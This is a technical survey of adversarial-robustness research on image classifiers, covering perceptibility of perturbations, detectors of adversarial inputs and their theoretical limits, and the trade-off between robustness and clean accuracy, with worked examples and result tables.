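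A classifier can become robust on MNIST by ignoring changes that people can see, because most of the pixels are almost fully black or white. Suppose it first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A perturbation of at most 0.4 per pixel can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so rounding removes it entirely. But people can see a stroke drawn at 0.4 on a black background, and such a stroke may turn one digit into another. Ignoring these strokes doesn't lower the classifier's test accuracy, since ordinary MNIST digits have no long grey strokes. Tramèr and colleagues made such failures less frequent by also training on shifted and rotated digits, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

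### Why a norm cannot measure "looks the same"

A smaller budget would avoid these cases, but no single budget separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. If a "1" is drawn as a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white, an L2 change of √40, or about 6.3. Tramèr and colleagues turned a "3" into a "5" by changing only 20 pixels, an L2 change of at most √20, or about 4.5. Turning one digit into another can therefore take a smaller L2 change than moving a digit by one pixel. The two changes are the same size in the L∞ norm if at least one pixel in each goes from black to white.

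A change of limited size can also replace the object in a photograph, especially when the object is small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird looking the same. A classifier that correctly labels the original and keeps that label under every change of this length must mislabel the pineapple. If its label does change in some cases, it may still be open to attack.

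Finding a perfect measure of similarity is provably as hard as the classification task itself. If a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new image correctly. The new image would get the label of the nearest example.

### Where the premise holds

For photographs, the 2013 premise that people can't see the alterations holds well at the distortion sizes that make ordinary networks fail. The average distortion for AlexNet was less than two steps, a size that people mostly overlook. The MNIST distortion of about fifteen steps is easier to see, but it is far below the 77 steps (a budget of 0.3) at which people relabelled about a fifth of the automatically altered digits.

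When changes are larger, their pattern matters as much as their size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels at 8 steps, but in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people looking at larger photographs made few errors at 16 steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a patterned change of 16 steps made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and another study in which changes of 25 steps reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

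## Can a detector tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones?

A detector can often identify a batch that contains adversarial inputs, but reliably judging whether a single input is adversarial is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. Many detectors work well when the attacker ignores them. If the attacker knows about the detector, letting the defence refuse to answer seems to only about double the size of the changes it can withstand.

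### Two signals that something is wrong

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, explain that researchers turned to detection because most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed. Detection seemed easier because a detector only has to reject an altered picture of a dog, without working out that it shows a dog. If adversarial inputs are as improbable as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, a test for improbability should catch them.

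The most direct test estimates the probability density near the new input. Kernel density estimation centres a small bell curve on each of many ordinary inputs and averages their heights at the new input. A low average means few ordinary inputs are close by.

Density can miss inputs whose neighbours are close but oddly arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If ordinary inputs lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. Local intrinsic dimensionality is the value of m that fits the growth around one particular input. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate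 is

> −1 / (average over i of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)).

For example, four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4 give 7.6. An input just off the data manifold will tend to resemble the second case, because its neighbours can't be closer to it than the manifold is. Ma and colleagues add that its neighbours probably come from the manifolds of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the normal point has a local intrinsic dimensionality of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

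They tested both signals on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. For the dimensionality test, they estimated dimensionality at every layer of a network, using the activations of 100 ordinary images at a time, and trained a simple classifier on the estimates. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

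| Attack | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Repeated steps, stopping at the first error | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Repeated steps, fixed number | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 85.8% | 95.9% |
| Optimisation for the smallest change | 91.4% | 98.9% |

Some of the harmless images contained random noise of the same size as the attack, and their dimensionality was close to that of clean images. The detector was therefore responding to the pattern of the change as well as its size.

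Even a high score may not be enough in practice, because most inputs are ordinary. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only about one in 54 flagged inputs will be adversarial.

These attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Standard attacks can often produce a signal that isn't necessary for fooling a network. Researchers continue to propose such signals. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a mask across each picture and measure how uncertain the classifier becomes. They report detection accuracy above 62% in most cases, and up to 96.5%, on CIFAR-10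 images altered by standard attacks.

### One input or many

A measurement that is too weak to identify a single adversarial input may still identify a batch of them. Suppose the measurement averages 0 on ordinary inputs and 0.5 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A test that flags 5% of ordinary inputs will catch only 13% of adversarial ones. But the average of a batch varies less than a single measurement, so a test on the average, with the same rate of false alarms, will catch 72% of batches of 20 adversarial inputs and 97% of batches of 50.

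Mixing in ordinary inputs weakens the signal again. If only a fifth of the batch is adversarial, the average shifts by 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the batch has to be about 25 times as large (1,250 inputs instead of 50) for the test to work as well.

### From a detector to a classifier

For single inputs, Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. He treats a detector as a classifier with one additional answer, "reject". It is robust on an ordinary input x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

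- It gives x the correct label.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything.

Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input. The classifier first runs the detector on a possibly altered input z and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input. If there is none, it guesses.

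This classifier is correct on every z within ε/2 of x, provided the detector is robust on x at distance ε. If the detector labels z, the label is correct because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector doesn't reject x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality (going from x to x′ by way of z can't be shorter than going directly),

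> d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance. The detector therefore labels x′ correctly too. Since this holds for each input separately, the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including those given by the L2 and L∞ norms.

Suppose inputs are numbers, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 6. The detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 "cat" and inputs from 5 to 7 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust on both animals at distance 4, because moving either one by up to 4 never puts it in the other's range. If an attacker moves the cat to 2, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches within distance 2 of that input, from 0 to 4, finds "cat" as the only label, and answers correctly. If the attacker could move the cat to 3, the search would run from 1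 to 5 and could return either label. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the detector's distance.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender sends each binary digit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

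He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has another input within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different label. If it accepted an altered input with the wrong label, everything within ε/2 of that input would have the same wrong label, including the point halfway back to the original, where a robust classifier must be right. This can reduce clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects ordinary inputs that are too close to the classifier's boundary.

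### What an impractical classifier implies

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 detector meant to withstand changes of 8 brightness steps, the search covers changes of up to 4 steps in either direction to each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10²⁹³¹ pictures. Gradient methods can search such a space quickly, but a neural network's output is too irregular to guarantee that they will find an accepted picture when one exists.

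The classifier Tramèr constructs is impossibly slow, but he argues that it would still be an achievement, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust without collecting more data, even with unlimited computing time. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new ones. His construction needs no additional training data because it uses the detector as it is, so a claim to detect attacks at distance ε should be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2. This part of the argument is a judgement about current methods, since on some artificial tasks robust learning is possible but takes too much computation.

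Tramèr applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he calculated a lower limit on the implied robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives a lower limit of 56%. The table compares some of the detectors' claimed robust accuracies with those of the best classifiers he knew of at half the distance.

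| Detector | Dataset | L2 distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection, at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| A detector published in 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| The same detector | MNIST | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |

For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Another reason the last row can't be right is that its distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually replace a digit with a genuine example of a different one, which the detector should not reject.

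The theorem doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, but most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. The two exceptions claimed less than the best classifiers already achieved, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt or trust them.

Certificates provide a check that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. One certified classifier had a proven robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% at an L∞ distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had nearly the same accuracy at twice the distance, with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Rejection therefore seems to give a real benefit, about as large as the theorem predicts.

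The theorem does not cover every kind of attack. An adversarial patch, for example, can change one block of pixels by any amount, and researchers usually measure it by the size of the block. That measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the proof doesn't apply to patches. The theorem also assumes that the detector judges each input separately.

### Testing a batch

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whole batches of incoming images by comparing them with a reference set of clean ones, using activations from the classifier's last layer before the output. It then shuffles the two sets together many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. If the incoming images are clean and come from the same distribution as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

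Earlier batch tests mainly compared the two sets' average positions in a space of features, and needed large batches. In one check, such a test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD instead compares how widely the activations are spread within each set and how much each image's activations vary when the tester adds Gaussian noise to the image, then combines the results.

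Zhou and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against their own test. The table shows how often the test detected batches of only adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| Images in the batch | USAD, ordinary attack | USAD, adaptive attack | Spread alone, adaptive attack | Noise response alone, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% | 38.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.4% |
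| 30 | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 76.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% | 91.4% |

These experiments are the best evidence here on whether adversarial images are statistically ordinary. The adversarial images tested clearly do not behave like draws from the data distribution, even when the attacker tries to hide the difference, so a network can fail on them and still generalise well. But a better adaptive attack could lower these detection rates.

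An attacker can also make detection harder by sending fewer altered images. With the ordinary attack and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches in which 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were clean. Comparing the spread alone detected 78% in the second case, but it was the weaker of the two under the adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues did not combine the adaptive attack with mostly clean batches in these tests, so the figures don't show how well USAD would handle both.

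A batch alarm has a more limited use than a single-input detector. It can prompt an operator to inspect images from a suspicious source or limit how quickly that source can send them, but it doesn't reliably identify which images are adversarial. A harmless change in the incoming images may also set it off. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer may never send enough images to be noticed.

### Refusing to answer after seeing the test inputs

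Looking at many inputs together can also give guarantees against attacks of any size. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that has labelled training examples and receives a set of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen freely. The learner may refuse to label some of them, but it must make few mistakes on the rest and seldom refuse inputs from the training distribution.

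The simplest example is a rule that labels points "yes" inside an unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. If the training examples include some "yes" labels, each end of the interval must lie between the outermost "yes" on that side and the next "no". The learner can decline to label points in those two gaps and label every other point correctly.

If every training example is a "no", the interval lies in one of the gaps between neighbouring examples, but the learner can't tell which. Without seeing the test inputs, it would have to refuse in every gap or risk an attacker repeatedly sending an input it gets wrong. If it can see them, it can refuse only in gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answer "no" everywhere else. It then makes at most k mistakes, because the interval lies within a single gap.

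Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other families of rules. It trains a classifier h in the usual way, then looks for another rule in the family that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The training data give little basis for choosing between the two, so Rejectron refuses every input on which they disagree. It repeats this search until it finds no more such rules.

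With n training examples and n test inputs, the rates of mistakes and unnecessary refusals are at most about

> √(d/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, so with 20,000 examples the bound is about 1%. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training distribution, the corresponding figure is d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some cost of this kind is unavoidable when the attacker can choose the test inputs.

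The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows h and has unlimited computing power. It doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, because the learner decides what to refuse only after seeing the attacker's inputs, whereas the detector in the theorem is fixed in advance. The guarantee does require that the true rule belong to a known family of limited complexity, and that there be a practical way to find the best rule in that family. Neither is established for deep networks that classify photographs. The guarantee also allows the learner to refuse most test inputs if they differ greatly from the training data.

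### When correcting is possible but detecting is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares refusing an input with computing a better answer to it. In its setting, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker who has seen the model chooses a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. Defence by detection succeeds if the model's own answers are mostly right or the defender flags the batch. Defence by mitigation lets the defender replace the model's answers, and succeeds if the new answers are mostly right or the defender flags the batch. Either way, the defender must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

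For classification, they prove that each kind of defence can be turned into the other. A defender who can detect attacks can return the model's answers along with the flag. A defender who can mitigate attacks can compare the new answers with the model's and flag the batch if many differ. Each input has only one correct label, so where the new answer is right, any disagreement means the model is wrong.

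Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one requires little extra computation and sets no limit on how far the attacker can change an input. But its guarantee is weaker, because the mitigating defender may still flag a batch instead of answering it, so it doesn't give a fast way to build a robust classifier that must always answer.

The argument fails when an input has many correct answers, as a request to a text generator does. Two good answers will usually differ, so disagreement no longer reveals a mistake. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which having many correct answers is decisive. Every input has a level of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level k is another input about √k levels higher. A model trained on K samples can handle levels only up to roughly K. An attacker can feed the model its own answers and, after about √K rounds, reach an input that is too hard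 for it.

Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides their level, so a detector can't distinguish an encrypted input that is too hard for the model from one that the model can answer. But the encryption scheme allows calculations on encrypted data, so a defender with about √K fresh samples (on the order of a thousand for a model trained on a million) can extend the input by the required number of levels without knowing its starting level.

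Gluch and Goldwasser prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that no detector works for this task, even one that uses far more samples than the training did. They built the task for the proof, so the result doesn't show that the same gap exists for the text generators people use.

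## Must a classifier lose accuracy to become robust?

Almost every classifier trained to resist attack is less accurate on ordinary inputs than a comparable classifier with ordinary training. Researchers have proved that this loss is unavoidable for some artificial data distributions, and that for others it disappears with more data or a more flexible classifier. They do not yet know which kind photographs resemble.

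### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input x with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. It looks for the θ that minimises

> E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], with the maximum over all perturbations δ of size at most ε,

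where y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. This is a min-max problem, because the minimisation over weights contains a maximisation over perturbations.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a neural network, so the training program approximates it. It gives each image in a batch a random perturbation within the budget, then strengthens the perturbation with several steps of projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Old perturbations soon stop working because the weights keep changing, so the program has to compute new ones for every update. With ten steps per perturbation, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

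Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with correct labels, could improve accuracy on ordinary images by providing extra training data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found such an improvement when the training set was small, especially on MNIST. As they added training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary images than networks with ordinary training.

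### The cost in published models

Researchers who publish a defence usually report its clean accuracy without saying how accurate an undefended model would be. In VanillaBench, released in July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

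| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

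Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model often has a better architecture. For 90 of the robust models, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model with the same architecture. The accuracy gaps were narrower in these comparisons, but only one of the 90 robust models was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 percentage points.

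The two models in a pair may have been trained differently, so these are still not controlled experiments. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at the L∞ budget used extra training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and hid some of the loss. For many of the ImageNet architectures, the ordinary model's accuracy comes from an older training recipe, although models trained with an improved one were available. The true loss of accuracy could therefore be larger than the last column shows.

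The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on ImageNet has narrowed. The mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best accuracy of ordinary models rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable, and they construct a distribution for which they prove it is. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features is weak, following a normal distribution with mean ηy, where η is small, and standard deviation 1.

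Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The shift is only 6% of each weak feature's standard deviation, and it is too small to change the sign of the reliable feature. A classifier that uses only that feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

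No cleverer combination of the features escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

> 19δ.

So a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can get at most 19% right under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can get at most 76% right.

The bound depends on how the classifier handles disagreements between the reliable feature and the weak ones. On ordinary inputs, the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features usually contradict it. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class, so in 95% of inputs the reliable feature is now right and the weak features are misleading. The classifier cannot recognise the attack, so it still follows the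 reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

More training data would not help, because the bound covers every classifier, including the most accurate one. The training method still matters. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when η is slightly larger, ordinary training of a common type of linear classifier gives robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training finds the solution that depends on the reliable feature.

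They also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training ignored all pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. They also made an ordinarily trained classifier robust by giving it only the more strongly related pixels, and adding weaker ones made it more accurate but less robust. The weak pixels resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues later studied in photographs.

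### How much accuracy the best robust classifier gives up

The conflict doesn't require a feature with a fixed error rate. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two Gaussian classes that have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance. If the features are independent, the best classifier against an L2 attacker gives feature i the weight

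> μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where λᵢ is the variance of the feature. The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the budget. Without an attacker, a feature that hardly varies can get a very large weight even if its mean is small. A positive τ limits that weight.

The formula gives the exact loss of clean accuracy that robustness requires in the earlier example of cats and dogs, where shape had a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and texture a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier gives texture ten times the weight of shape and has a clean accuracy of 99.8%. For an attack budget of 0.5, τ is about 0.24, which reduces texture's weight to a fifth of shape's. Clean accuracy falls to 97.9% and robust accuracy rises from almost zero to about 85%. No amount of data would remove the loss of 1.9 points, because these figures already assume perfect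 knowledge of the distribution.

If all the features have the same variance, τ scales every weight by the same factor and the classifier's answers do not change. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust. In this setting, the conflict arises only when the features that carry information about the class have different variances.

Kumano mainly studies transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. He proves that adversarial training can reduce their clean accuracy even with unlimited tasks and examples. In experiments on two-class tasks with photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

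### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reject the idea that the conflict is inherent in image classification. They measured the smallest L∞ distances between images of different classes. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each image by at most ε cannot turn images from both classes into the same input. The table gives the measured distances, converted to brightness steps out of 255. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

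| Dataset | Budget ε | Between training images of different classes | From a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget if we exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. Changing both images within the budget could reduce that difference by at most 16 steps.

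Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are separated. Suppose all possible members of each class are known, and members of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest member. If an attacker changes an image of a dog by less than r, the result is still within r of the original image and more than r from every member of another class, so the label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

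The proof is sound, but the measurements don't establish that its condition holds for the classes as a whole. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, although their theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on new examples from it. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart in the L∞ norm. That is over 30 times 0.12, which is twice the budget of 0.06. The distance is so large because, among so many features, at least one almost always differs greatly.

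Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. That conclusion requires the images in a dataset to represent the full extent of each class. They correctly point out that the classes in the rival example overlap because Gaussian distributions have no outer limit, but measuring distances in a sample would not reveal this overlap. The result also doesn't show how to classify new images, since a new photograph of a dog may be far from every known photograph and slightly closer to one of a cat than to any of a dog.

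### Too few examples

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, training must be failing to find it. One likely reason is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model.

Their setting has two Gaussian classes centred on θ and −θ, with the same amount of noise in every direction. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner reverses the sign of the training examples from the negative class, then averages all the examples to get a weight vector w. It classifies a new input x by the sign of w · x.

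| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | about 30% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | over 99% |

One example is enough for clean accuracy because the signal adds up over 10,000 coordinates, contributing about 10,000 to the score w · x, while most of the noise cancels. But the weights are still mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1, and the attacker can use all of them. Changing every coordinate by 0.5 in the worst direction shifts the score by about 20,000, twice the signal. With ten examples, the average size of the weights falls to about 1.5 and the attacker's shift falls to about 7,500, which is less than the signal.

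With enough examples, a classifier in this setting can become robust without losing clean accuracy. The shortage of examples becomes more severe in higher dimensions. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates the general version, in which θ has length √d and the noise has a standard deviation of at most d^(1/4)/32. One example is enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robustness can grow about as fast as √d/log d. Wang and colleagues add that a number of unlabelled examples on the order of √d can close the gap.

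Experiments on images also suggest a failure to generalise. Yang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network fitted its training images well, with 99.8% accuracy without an attack and 93.5% under attack. On test images, its accuracy fell to 83.5% without an attack and 43.5% under attack. The ordinary network was 93.8% accurate on test images without an attack.

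Reducing this overfitting helped on some datasets. Yang and colleagues combined several robust training methods with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one method's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the 96.7% clean accuracy of an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, every robust method's clean accuracy stayed more than seven points below the ordinary network's.

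Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the way adversarial training treats difficult images. Wang and colleagues identified CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget could cause it to misclassify. Training with weaker perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while doing the same on the other images made the network much less robust. A training method based on this finding balanced clean and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods.

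### Correct examples that make a learner worse

A shortage of data explains why robustness is hard to learn, but adding data can reduce clean accuracy even when the new examples are correctly labelled. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can happen when several rules fit the training data and the learner selects the wrong one.

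They show it with a learner that predicts a number from three coordinates and chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the second coordinate is irrelevant, and the only example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. The learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1). The coordinates vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Only the first weight is wrong, and it is off by 1, so the learner's mean squared error equals the first coordinate's variance, which is 1.

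If we add the example (1, 1, 0), which also has the correct value 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The learner now gives equal weight to a relevant coordinate and an irrelevant one. Because the irrelevant coordinate varies far more, the learner's mean squared error rises to 2.75, even though both examples were correct.

Unlabelled inputs can prevent this, because they show how much each coordinate varies. A learner can fit both examples while keeping its predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to those of the original learner. It then chooses weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and its error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear problems of this kind, a learner trained this way never has a higher clean error than the original learner.

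The version for neural networks, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images. That network then labels many unlabelled images, and a second network learns from both sets by adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone at every size of labelled set they tried, with the largest gains for small sets. Yang and colleagues tested a version without unlabelled images, and its clean accuracy was at least about nine points below that of an ordinary network, so the additional images seem to matter.

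*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for a staircase-shaped function. A learner with few examples can fit a straight line that is roughly right everywhere. If it must also match the flat step around each example, it may fit a curve that bends sharply elsewhere and gives large errors on less common inputs. More examples narrow the gap between training with and without this requirement, and self-training mostly removes it.

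### Classifiers that are too simple

Even unlimited data would not help a classifier that cannot represent a robust rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51% of the time. A linear classifier that adds up 100,000 such features is almost always right, because the sum is typically about 2,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 316. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change every feature by 0.5, which shifts the sum by 50,000 and reverses the prediction.

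Using fewer features makes a linear classifier harder to attack but less accurate. With one feature, it is 51% accurate with or without an attack. With three, it is 51.5% accurate on ordinary inputs but 13.3% accurate under attack, because it withstands the attack only when all three features are correct. A slightly more complex classifier avoids this trade-off by first rounding every feature to +1 or −1, which removes the perturbation completely and lets it use all 100,000 features safely.

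Rounding works only because ordinary features take two values, so Nakkiran also gives an example in which robustness requires a far more complex classifier. Each input contains an extremely hard puzzle and a faint feature that gives the answer. A simple classifier can use the faint feature to classify every unperturbed input correctly. An attacker can erase that feature with a small perturbation, and the classifier must then solve the puzzle. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

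Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that simplicity explains the results for deep networks, because they can fit even randomly labelled training data. But fitting known examples is easier than computing the right answer for new ones. A network could memorise the answers to a million of Nakkiran's puzzles and still fail on the next. Nakkiran also suggests that training may produce simpler networks than the architecture could represent, and he cites earlier evidence that larger networks become more robust up to a point.

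### Small budgets and flexible classifiers

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow a classifier to divide the space into two classes in any way. They compare the classifier that performs best under attack with the Bayes classifier, which chooses the more probable class for every input and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. As the budget ε shrinks, the boundary of the robust classifier approaches the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded region, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

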